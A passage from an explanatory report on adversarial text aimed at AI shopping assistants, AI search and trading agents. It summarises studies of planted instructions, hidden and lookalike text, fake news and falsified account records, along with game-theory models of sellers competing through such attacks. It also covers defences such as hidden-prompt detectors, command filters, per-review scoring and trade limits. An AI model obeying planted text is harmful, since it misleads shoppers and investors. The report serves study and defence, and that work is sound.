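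In *TradeTrap* (2025), Yan, Mei and colleagues found a larger effect from fake news. They tested agents that traded about 100 large stocks, including technology stocks, for one month without fees. One agent, which could choose its own tools, earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% with no news and 5.26% with coordinated fake news, so fake news left it worse off than no news. With genuine news, the agent put up to 80% of its portfolio into one stock, so it took large risks even without the attack.

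Yan and colleagues conclude that fake news barely affected a second agent, which followed fixed steps, but their results don't establish this. They report that the agent returned 5.83% with fake news, but they don't report its return with genuine news. In their other experiments, it earned only about 0.9% without an attack.

The largest loss in TradeTrap, 61.02%, came from falsified account records, not news. The researchers altered the records that the second agent read so that they always showed it holding shares, and it kept selling them. An attacker would need access to the system to do this, as with the corrupted data tools for investment advisers.

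| Study | Access that an outside author lacks | Effect on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The prediction model's parameters | Extra loss of 32% of starting capital in about two years |
| Rizvani and colleagues | The ability to alter published headlines | Average loss of 3.2 to 3.7 points in 14 months, 17.7 at worst |
| Wang and Saxena | None, except that the text always reached the agent | From an average loss of $309 to an average gain of $1,309 in two months |
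| Liu and colleagues (AutoRedTrader) | The agent's instructions, returns and decisions | From 23.50% to 22.27% in 60 days |
| Yan and colleagues (TradeTrap), fake news | The ability to replace news in the agent's feed | From 11.59% to 5.26% in one month |
| Yan and colleagues (TradeTrap), false records | Control of the agent's account data | Loss of 61.02% in one month |

### What the simulations leave out

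All these trading simulations are *backtests*, which replay historical prices and calculate what a system would have earned. The prices don't react to the fake news or to the trades it causes. This may be realistic enough if nobody else believes the story. The agent then trades for a bad reason at a normal price and may gain or lose, which helps to explain the mixed results.

If other traders also believe a false report, a backtest can miss most of the loss. Suppose the report drives a share from $100 to $95, the agent sells at $95, and the price recovers before the agent buys back at $100. The agent has lost about 5% of its position's value. A backtest that uses the original prices would record both trades at $100 and show no loss.

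False news can move market prices. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. But those hackers controlled one of the most trusted news accounts in the world, while an ordinary attacker would have to reach many traders from a much less trusted source.

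Many agents reading the same post might have a similar effect. In the backtest by Wang and Saxena, each false story with good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock. If 10,000 such agents reacted together (an invented number), they would place $160 million of buy orders. Somebody who bought the stock beforehand could sell it to them at a higher price, though that requires money and a brokerage account as well as a post. Wang and Saxena did not simulate many agents trading together, and despite their paper's title, their experiments show changed trades, not a crash. They also know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved in the 2013 crash.

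Backtests that trade once a day also get the timing wrong for fast-moving news. The simulations by Rizvani and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena executed orders at the next market opening. By then, a company would often have had hours to deny a false story, but the simulated feed contained no denial. An agent that traded within seconds would act before any denial appeared, at prices that daily data don't include.

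Wang and Saxena tested whether other news would weaken the effect of the false story. They added up to 240 headlines to the feed, and the attack still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tried. However, the extra headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none were about the company. They acknowledge that genuine reports contradicting the story would be a stronger test. Small companies could be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer reports to contradict a false one and modest orders can move their prices. These studies mostly used large companies or Bitcoin, so they offer little evidence on this.

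None of the simulations included a person who had to approve the trades. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade. Only nine said they used AI to score news sentiment or planned to. The survey did not measure how often such an error would get past a firm's staff and loss limits.

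The attacker must also get the text into the feed. Anyone can post on X, but 16 of the 27 professionals said data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news for their models, and a provider may never pick up an anonymous post. Changing an existing headline is even harder because it requires a dishonest editor or a break-in somewhere between the publisher and the trader. If an outsider had a 1% chance of changing a headline (another invented figure), the average loss of 3.67 points would become an expected loss of about 0.04 points.

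A company already has this access to its own announcements. Rizvani and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its financial filings so that analysts' search software misses it. Lookalike letters in a press release might similarly hide bad news from a trading system, which would keep holding the stock while human readers saw the news and sold.

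## What happens when every seller writes for the machine?

If adversarial text works for one seller, its rivals have a reason to use it too. Some of the companies that Microsoft caught planting messages in assistants' memory were in the same industry, so they may already be competing this way. Most experiments let only one seller attack, so they can't show what happens when several do it at once.

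### Four listings and a growing number of attackers

Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend a product from four fictitious listings, and varied how many of the pages contained attack text. A seller could raise its recommendation rate by adding attack text, no matter how many rivals had already done so. But rates fell as more pages contained it, and when all four did, every product was recommended less often than when none did.

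When all sellers attack, they can all lose, because a search engine may recommend several products or none. Without attacks, the engine could recommend several cameras in one answer. An attacking page typically included an instruction to mention only one camera, and the engine could not follow several such instructions at once. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when the search results contained more than one attack. If a model always had to pick one of four similar listings, each would be chosen in about a quarter of runs whether all of them attacked or none did.

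Recommendation rates can also exaggerate the sellers' losses. Suppose an assistant used to recommend all four cameras in every run, but now recommends each one alone in 20% of runs and nothing in the rest. Each camera's recommendation rate has fallen from 100% to 20%. But if every shopper buys one of the recommended cameras at random, each camera's share of shoppers has fallen only from 25% to 20%. When Nestaas and colleagues ran tests with books, nearly every book that a model recommended alone had attack text on its page. They did not measure purchases, so it's unclear how much money the sellers would have lost.

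The pattern held in two modes of Bing, with five cameras instead of four, and with three wordings of the request, although its severity varied between models. Nestaas and colleagues also report that products did worse when several attackers competed with real cameras or books. That evidence is weaker, because the runs with three attackers included four invented products and the runs with one attacker included only one. Each product therefore faced more competition in the three-attacker runs, regardless of the attacks.

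An honest news plugin could benefit when its competitors attacked. When several plugins attacked, Claude 3 Opus returned to its usual choice, the neutral plugin, or chose none. Single-source providers always gained by attacking GPT-4 Turbo, but when several attacked, the model chose their plugins less often overall.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Nestaas and colleagues call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this kind of game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. The table gives invented recommendation rates for two sellers, A and B.

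| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 60%, B 60% | A 30%, B 80% |
| **A attacks** | A 80%, B 30% | A 45%, B 45% |

Attacking takes A from 60% to 80% if B refrains, and from 30% to 45% if B attacks, so A attacks in either case. B has the same incentives, so both attack and get 45%, when each would have had 60% if neither attacked.

Sellers usually compete for months or years, however, and the fear of retaliation may hold them back. Suppose that each seller refrains until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner, and because the seller may have left the market by then. If profit is proportional to the recommendation rate, refraining forever is worth at least as much as attacking now when

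60/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 45δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (80 − 60)/(80 − 45) ≈ 0.57.

A seller who attacks gains 20 points once and then loses 15 points in every later round, so attacking benefits only sellers who care little about the future.

A "round" here lasts as long as the rival takes to notice the attack and respond. An established shop that discounts future profits by 10% a year would meet the condition unless its rival took almost six years to respond, but a seller who plans to disappear next month would not. The threat of retaliation deters no one if the rival never notices the attack, and hidden text is hard to notice. Even when both sellers meet the condition, restraint is possible but not certain, because a seller who expects the other to attack in every round still does best by attacking.

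### Cost, success and patience

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, adds costs and failed attacks to this game. Two identical sellers compete for a market worth 1 in each round. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market, and if no attack succeeds, they split it equally. If both succeed, they split a market worth only β, which is less than 1 because poor recommendations drive users away. The average payoffs are

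- R = 1/2 for each seller if neither attacks,
- T = (1 + p)/2 − c for a seller who attacks alone,
- Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c for each seller if both attack.

With permanent retaliation, sellers can sustain restraint if their discount factor is at least

δ* = (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²).

A higher attack cost makes restraint easier. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.4, raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.31, and at a cost of 0.25 or more, even a single attack is unprofitable. A higher β has the opposite effect, because sellers lose less when both attack.

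The effect of the success probability is less obvious. The table shows the threshold from Hu's formula with β = 0.4. A higher threshold means restraint requires more patience.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Threshold if an attack costs 0.05 | Threshold if an attack costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (attacking gains nothing) | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.63 |

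Suppose attacks cost 0.01 and sellers have a discount factor of 0.7. Sellers can sustain restraint when attacks succeed 90% of the time, but not if a new defence cuts the success rate to 20%, because the defence weakens retaliation as well as the first attack. The first attacker's gain is proportional to the success rate, p, while the damage to the market when both attack is proportional to p², so the deterrent shrinks faster than the gain from attacking. If attacks are free, the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint is 1/(1 + (1 − β)p), which always rises as p falls.

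Weakening attacks therefore doesn't always make them less common, but even if they become more common, they may not do more harm. If both sellers are already attacking and each attack has a 90% chance of success, at least one succeeds in 99% of rounds. At a 20% chance of success, that falls to 36%. The defence backfires only if sellers had been holding back for fear of retaliation, and the companies Microsoft caught were clearly not holding back.

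The result also depends on permanent retaliation. Hu considers a milder rule, *tit-for-tat*, in which the rival answers one attack with one attack and then stops. Under tit-for-tat, the threshold is 1 − 2c/p. If the cost is fixed, this threshold falls as attacks get weaker, so the paradox disappears. But restraint requires more patience. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.80, compared with 0.62 under permanent retaliation.

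Hu also identifies "futile defense regions", where limiting the success rate of attacks has no effect on the incentive to attack. With a fixed cost, a discount factor of 0.6 and β = 0.4, the payoff from attacking is highest at a success rate of about 56%, so a defence that limits the rate to 70% would change nothing. This assumes that both sellers' attacks are always equally strong, so a seller that chooses a stronger attack also faces stronger retaliation. If a seller could strengthen only its own attack at no extra cost, it would always want the strongest one available, and any limit would reduce its payoff.

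Several features of real markets make restraint harder than in the basic model. A seller may pay for attack text once and leave it on a page for years. If sellers pay the cost of 0.05 only in the first round, the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.73. Sellers also differ, and one with cheap attacks, effective attacks or little patience can end the restraint for everybody. Hu assumes that sellers see each other's attacks after every round, but acknowledges that real sellers see only signs such as rankings, citations and traffic, which would make restraint even harder.

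A successful attacker also gains more when there are more sellers. With two sellers its share of the market goes from half to the whole, and with ten it goes from a tenth to the whole. If attacks are free and succeed half the time, and an all-out fight would destroy the market, the threshold is 0.33 with two sellers and 0.82 with ten. Hu argues that once many sellers are attacking, additional attackers can make restraint easier because they have to share the gains. That argument needs checking, because Hu's payoff formula for many sellers doesn't match the two-seller formula when the number of sellers is two.

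Hu estimates realistic costs by dividing the $15 to $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent on running models in their experiments by an assumed profit of $1,000 to $100,000 per round. The resulting cost is between 0.00015 and 0.45 as a fraction of profit. For a profitable search term, it would be near the bottom of that range and do little to discourage attacks. The estimate leaves out penalties for being caught, which could matter much more than the cost of running a model.

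### Companies that write for software

Hu's results are theoretical, but company reports offer large-scale evidence that writers adapt to automated readers. Listed US companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and some investors use software to score the tone of those reports. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether companies choose their words with this software in mind. An earlier draft of the paper describes how Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid saying words that algorithms might pick up.

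Cao and colleagues measured machine readership using the SEC's download records. They treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, and they also counted known web crawlers. For each new report, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's reports from roughly the previous year, so the measure reflects the readership the company could expect when it wrote the report. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. The heaviest users included hedge funds known for automated trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

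When expected machine downloads were higher, the first profitable trades in a company's shares came sooner after it published a report, though a download doesn't prove that software scored the text.

Companies with many machine readers may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked for a *natural experiment*, an outside event that should affect some companies more than others. In 2011, the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Almost three-quarters of the negative words in an older, general-purpose Harvard dictionary, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. The new list became standard in scoring software. If companies were writing for that software, those with the most machine readers should have cut the words on the new list after 2011, with no similar cut in the Harvard words.

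Cao and colleagues found this in reports from 2004 to 2016, excluding 2011. On average, words on the new list made up 1.63% of a report. After 2011, each increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a further fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in that share. In a 10,000-word report, that is about ten fewer negative words out of 163. The Harvard words showed no such fall, and in the paper's later draft they became slightly more common, which may mean companies were swapping in synonyms.

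Until 2011, reports with high and low machine readership had followed similar trends in their use of the two lists, so a long-running change in style is a less likely explanation. The date is not an exact cutoff, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009, but few researchers cited it before 2011.

The evidence about individual words is weaker. Words such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined" appeared 10% to 35% less often after 2011, but this comparison covers all companies, however many machine readers they had. The earlier years also include the 2008 financial crisis, so companies may have had less bad news to report afterwards.

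The second natural experiment followed Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that uses a word's context. A company can avoid the words on a published list, but replacing one word may not change how BERT classifies the sentence. Cao and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on financial text to count negative sentences in the part of annual reports where managers discuss results.

The SEC's download records ended in June 2017, so the researchers needed other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. Most investors chose those locations before AI mattered to them, so a company's writing is unlikely to have influenced the second measure. After 2018, negative sentences fell more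 at companies that scored higher on these measures. The scoring model dates from 2020, so before then companies can't have been tailoring their reports to that exact version.

### Adaptation or deceit?

These results are good evidence that companies adapt to automated readers, but they don't show that the reports became false. A company that writes "ended" instead of "terminated" may be describing the same event. Companies with more machine readers also made their tables and numbers easier for software to extract, which helps honest communication. To show deceit, researchers would have to compare the reports with what happened inside the companies and find bad news that the new wording hid or misstated.

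Companies seem to respond to the costs and benefits of a favourable tone, as Hu's model would predict. Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise money avoided negative words more, while companies with a higher risk of lawsuits avoided them less. An anonymous seller on the web may have much less to fear from a lawsuit than a listed company.

Managers may adapt their speech as well. Cao and colleagues used software to rate how positive the voices sounded in 43,462 recordings of calls with investors from 2010 to 2016. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.28 standard deviations higher on average. The result held when they allowed for whether the company's earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts.

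If every company could cut negative words without any drawbacks, the wording would soon be useless to investors' software, and no company would look better than its rivals. Cao and colleagues argue that the software's tone scores stay informative only because a favourable tone has greater drawbacks for some companies than for others.

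## Which defences help, and what do they miss?

Sellers will keep writing text to steer language models as long as it pays, so the companies that build assistants and trading agents need ways to limit its effect. Each defence works against some kinds of text and misses others. For example, a program that detects white text on a white background misses a fake review written in visible text.

| Defence | What it can stop | What gets through |
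|---|---|---|
| Comparing a page's text with what readers can see | Hidden passages | Anything visible |
| Replacing lookalike letters | Disguised names | Ordinary false sentences |
| Filtering out commands | Injected instructions | False claims and fake reviews |
| Reading each review separately | Attacks on other products | Large numbers of fake reviews |
| Checking claims against official records | Claims that a record contradicts | Rumours too new for any record |
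| Limits on positions and orders | Large losses from one bad choice | Small holdings of bad investments |

### Finding text that readers can't see

Murray's tool PhantomLint looks for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. It first compares each block of text with ten phrases typical of these prompts, such as requests for a positive review. If a passage is similar to one of them, the tool makes an image of that part of the page and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in it. Any suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image must be hidden.

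This comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. Murray tried methods including white text, tiny text, text behind images, text beyond the edge of the page and fonts that display every letter as a blank. PhantomLint detected the prompt in all 26 test documents. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and research papers, and none of the six with visible prompts.

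The 113 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Murray found most of those documents by searching for stock phrases similar to the ones on PhantomLint's list. A hidden passage that only praised a camera might not match any phrase on the list. The tool also checked 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference and raised three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.092%. The organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had since removed them or the tool missed them. Each paper took about 68 seconds to check on a laptop, which is too slow for a shopper waiting for an answer, though a search company could check pages in advance.

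PhantomLint flags suspicious text but leaves it in place. A stricter design would give the model only the words that OCR finds in an image of the page, which would remove hidden praise as well as hidden instructions. But it would also remove text that honest sites hide until a visitor clicks, such as text in collapsible sections, which Google explicitly allows.

Lookalike letters, which Murray did not test, need a different check because they are visible. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists both lookalike letters and invisible characters as ways to get past a language model's safety filters. Developers can replace lookalike letters using a table of easily confused characters, or flag any word that mixes alphabets. Either method should catch the Cyrillic letters that reduced returns in the trading simulation by Rizvani and colleagues.

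### Removing commands

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* describes a small language model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, that is designed to remove injected instructions from outside text. It receives the developer's request and the text, then writes a filtered copy, which the main model reads instead of the original.

The researchers trained it on about 19,000 examples, each a request with some accompanying text. They inserted a command taken from another example at the start, at the end or at a random point in the text. If u is the request, x the text with the command and x′ the text without it, training minimises

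L = −log p(x′ | u, x),

which is smallest when the filter is certain to reproduce the clean version. The training set also included texts with no planted command, so that the filter learned to leave those alone.

The filter needs the user's request because some texts legitimately contain commands. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email containing a to-do list has to read the commands in that list. When the researchers trained a version of the filter without the request, it stopped every attack in one test but also deleted many harmless sentences.

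DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, averaged over three tests. In one test, where GPT-4o acted as an assistant with access to several tools, the strongest standard attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without the filter and never with it. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 81.4% to 79.4%. A rival defence that rejected suspicious input cut that share to 36.6%. The researchers estimate that DataFilter adds 1% to 4% to the cost of a task and a little over half a second to the time it takes.

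These results come from attacks that made little effort to get past the filter. The researchers also tested an attacking model that had information about the defence and kept revising its text. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without the filter. They call this an unrealistic worst case, but a seller who can query a shop's assistant repeatedly could use a weaker version of the same method. Some of the successful texts presented the attacker's command as a necessary step in the user's task. This could be especially easy in shopping, where the user already wants a recommendation.

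None of the tests involved a choice between products, so the 2% figure may not apply to preference manipulation attacks. The filter also isn't designed to remove persuasive text, such as a false claim about an award.

Filtering might help a brand that a rival has framed by planting a clumsy instruction to the model, because a filter could delete the instruction before the model reads it. Paeng did not test a filter. In Paeng's tests, warnings did not restore the earbuds' chances of being chosen by Claude Opus, but the model had already read the instruction by then.

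### Limiting what one review can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs that stay secure even if the model fails to recognise an attack. In these designs, outside text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once the model has read it. For example, an assistant can fix its list of steps before it reads anything from outside. An instruction in a calendar entry then can't make it send an extra email, but it can still change the wording of an email that was already planned.

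That protection does little for a shopping assistant, because the attacker wants to change the recommendation itself. The assistant can't ignore the reviews either, since buyers may be the only people who know whether a toaster burns the bread.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for an assistant that summarises reviews. The simplest gives the model all the reviews in one prompt and offers no protection. In the second, the model must quote a review for every advantage and drawback it lists. Shoppers can check the quotes, but they have to do this themselves and also count how many reviews agree. The quotes also don't show why a product was left out of the recommendations, so an attack on a rival product could go unnoticed.

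In the third design, called *map-reduce*, a model reads each review separately and records only whether it fits fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The system then adds up the results for each product. An instruction in a review of one toaster can't affect the results for any other toaster. At most, it can get that toaster full marks in every category, which an ordinary glowing review could also do.

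A single review also has little weight when there are many others. If n reviews include k that call a toaster easy to use, and a seller adds m fake ones that agree, the share becomes

(k + m)/(n + m).

If 20 of 40 genuine reviews are favourable, one fake favourable review raises the share from 50% to 51.2%. If only 2 of 4 are favourable, one fake raises it from 50% to 60%, so the design offers little protection to products with few reviews. Shops also still have to keep out fake accounts, because 100 fake reviews added to the original 40 would raise the share to 85.7%.

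Fixed categories also lose detail. Without a category for durability, the assistant would miss repeated complaints that the lever breaks after a month. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose the categories first, which helps shoppers who don't know what to look for.

### Checking whether a claim is true

Some defences check the evidence itself. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them against sentences planted on sites where the public can post. One dropped all pages from those sites, which blocked the attack but made the agents' reports worse. These pages had supplied 17% to 23% of the web addresses that the three open systems retrieved. The other two screened the incoming text and the finished reports for anomalies, and neither was reliable.

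Such screening can easily miss planted text that looks normal. In one of the researchers' examples, a single sentence recommended an invented restaurant in Austin in words any diner might have used. Checking a business register would probably have shown that the restaurant did not exist. Moderators can also remove such text from the sites where it is posted. After an early version of the research became public, the people running a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was being targeted and changed how they moderated posts.

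Requiring several sources is a weak check if one person can write all of them. In SearchGEO, three sources that appeared independent were far more effective at steering models than one source falsely presented as an authority. A better rule would require at least one source that the seller could not have written, such as a regulator's register or a court record.

Official filings are especially useful for checking financial claims. US-listed companies report their revenue to the SEC, and mutual funds file their fees, so software can compare the figures on a promotional page with the filed ones. Companies write their own filings, but false statements in them carry legal risks that an anonymous blogger may never face.

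Filings are less useful for checking breaking news. A US-listed company generally has four business days to report a finance chief's departure, so a missing filing on the day of a rumour is only weak evidence that the rumour is false. A trading agent could wait for confirmation or make a smaller trade, but it would then respond late or only partly to news that turned out to be true. Many new cryptocurrencies have no comparable filings.

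### Comparing the choice with and without each document

A developer can also measure how much each document affects the choice, without first deciding whether it is true. With the notation from the first section, the influence of document j on the target is

Iⱼ = pₜ(q; all documents) − pₜ(q; all documents except dⱼ).

Suppose an adviser reads five pages about a group of funds, and the developer runs each version of the input 20 times. The results below are invented.

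| Pages the model reads | Runs in which it picks the target fund |
|---|---|
| All five | 60% |
| Without the issuer's page | 55% |
| Without the news article | 60% |
| Without the forum thread | 15% |
| Without the comparison site | 65% |
| Without the regulator's page | 60% |

The forum thread has an influence of 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The five-point changes could easily be due to chance. The developer can now check the thread's claims, or have the adviser leave the thread out until someone has checked them.

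With n documents and N runs of each version, the test takes (n + 1)N runs, which is 120 here instead of one. *DataFilter* estimates that GPT-5.1 costs about 1.4 cents per agent task, so 120 runs would cost about $1.70. Detecting an influence of 10 points with reasonable confidence would take about 200 runs of each version, or 1,200 in total, and cost about $17. That may be worth paying before investing somebody's savings, but not before recommending a $20 toaster.

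The test can miss a claim that appears on two pages. If the comparison site repeated the forum's false claim, the adviser might still pick the fund in 55% of runs when either page was removed, and the rate might drop to 15% only when both were. Testing every pair of the five pages would take another 200 runs. Testing every combination would take 32 versions of the input for five pages and more than a million for twenty. Removing pages in groups, such as all those that make the same claim or seem to have the same owner, takes fewer runs.

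A document can have a large influence and still be true. For example, a court record showing that a fund's manager committed fraud should change the recommendation a great deal. The developer can use the comparison only to decide which documents to check first.

### Controls on portfolios and trades

Financial firms can also limit the damage after a model has made a bad choice. The simplest control is a cap on each holding, like the 25% cap that reduced the loss in the five-fund example. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) proposes a wider set of checks. The model suggests orders, and an ordinary program uses fixed rules to approve or reject them before they go through.

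The rules cap each holding at 1.3 times an equal share of the portfolio, which is about 7.6% in a portfolio of 17 stocks, and each theme, such as healthcare, at 20%. An order must be large enough to justify its fee, and the program can reject any stock on a restricted list. In one example, the program chose an industrial company over an internet platform company with the highest quality score, because buying the platform company would have raised its theme from 23.0% to 30.7% of the portfolio.

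A promoter who inflated the platform company's score would have gained nothing in that case. But the same rule could favour an obscure investment in a theme the client doesn't yet own, because it would count as diversification.

The program also rejects advice that cites any fact missing from a fixed list. This catches facts the model made up, but it would miss a false claim from a planted page if the developer had used that page to compile the list.

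Barbieri and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 scenarios designed to be difficult. Without help, GPT-5.5 followed all the rules in 60% of runs and Opus in 53%. GPT-5.5's errors were all arithmetic, such as splitting a small purchase so that the client paid two fees instead of one. Opus often gave no amounts. Explaining the rules in words made little difference, but when a program worked out the fees, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 100% and Opus's to 99%.

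These results support leaving calculations and limits to ordinary software. They don't show how well the checks resist manipulation, because none of the scenarios contained planted text. Zeng and colleagues say researchers have tested many defences for financial AI only on simplified benchmarks, not in real operating conditions.

The proposed rules also don't check whether an investment suits the client. Developers could add a rule that compares each investment's risk score with the client's limit. The scores would have to come from a source separate from the adviser's tools, because self-checks did not improve the advice in *Sell Me This Stock*.

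Firms can also require a person to approve trades, which may give the company named in a false story time to deny it. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A firm could require approval only for large trades and those that are based on a single source, and show the reviewer which document changed the decision.

### Platform rules and securities law

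Platforms can penalise people who write adversarial text. Google's spam rules also cover AI answers, and it looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google also forbids automated queries, so a seller who used a program to test hundreds of wordings on its AI answers could break this rule even if the final text was true.

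In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses the experiments by Zhang and colleagues to argue that enforcement is harder when the text is on somebody else's site. Google can remove a spammer's own website from its results, but removing Reddit because of one misleading comment would also remove a lot of useful material. Google's penalties also apply only to its own search results, so other companies have to police their own.

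Securities law applies wherever the text appears. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits schemes to defraud and false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone from spreading false or misleading signals about a financial instrument, including over the internet, if they knew or should have known the information was false. The UK has kept a version of this rule.

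Neither rule depends on whether a person or a program reads the text first. Someone who makes up a takeover to get trading agents to buy a stock could therefore break the same laws as someone who does it to fool human investors. A hidden instruction to recommend a fund is less clear-cut because it may contain no false statement, although a court might treat it as part of a scheme to defraud. Some cryptocurrencies may fall outside these rules. Authorities also still have to identify an anonymous author and prove what that person knew.

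Firms that give advice or place trades have duties of their own. US brokers must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, and EU advisers must assess whether their advice suits the client. In 2024, the US brokerage regulator FINRA and the EU markets regulator ESMA both told firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI. A firm may therefore still be responsible for bad advice if a planted page influenced its model.

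The SEC also requires brokers with direct access to markets to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. An order of normal size based on a false story would pass those checks. No firm is legally required to adopt the full set of stricter rules that Barbieri and colleagues propose in their research.
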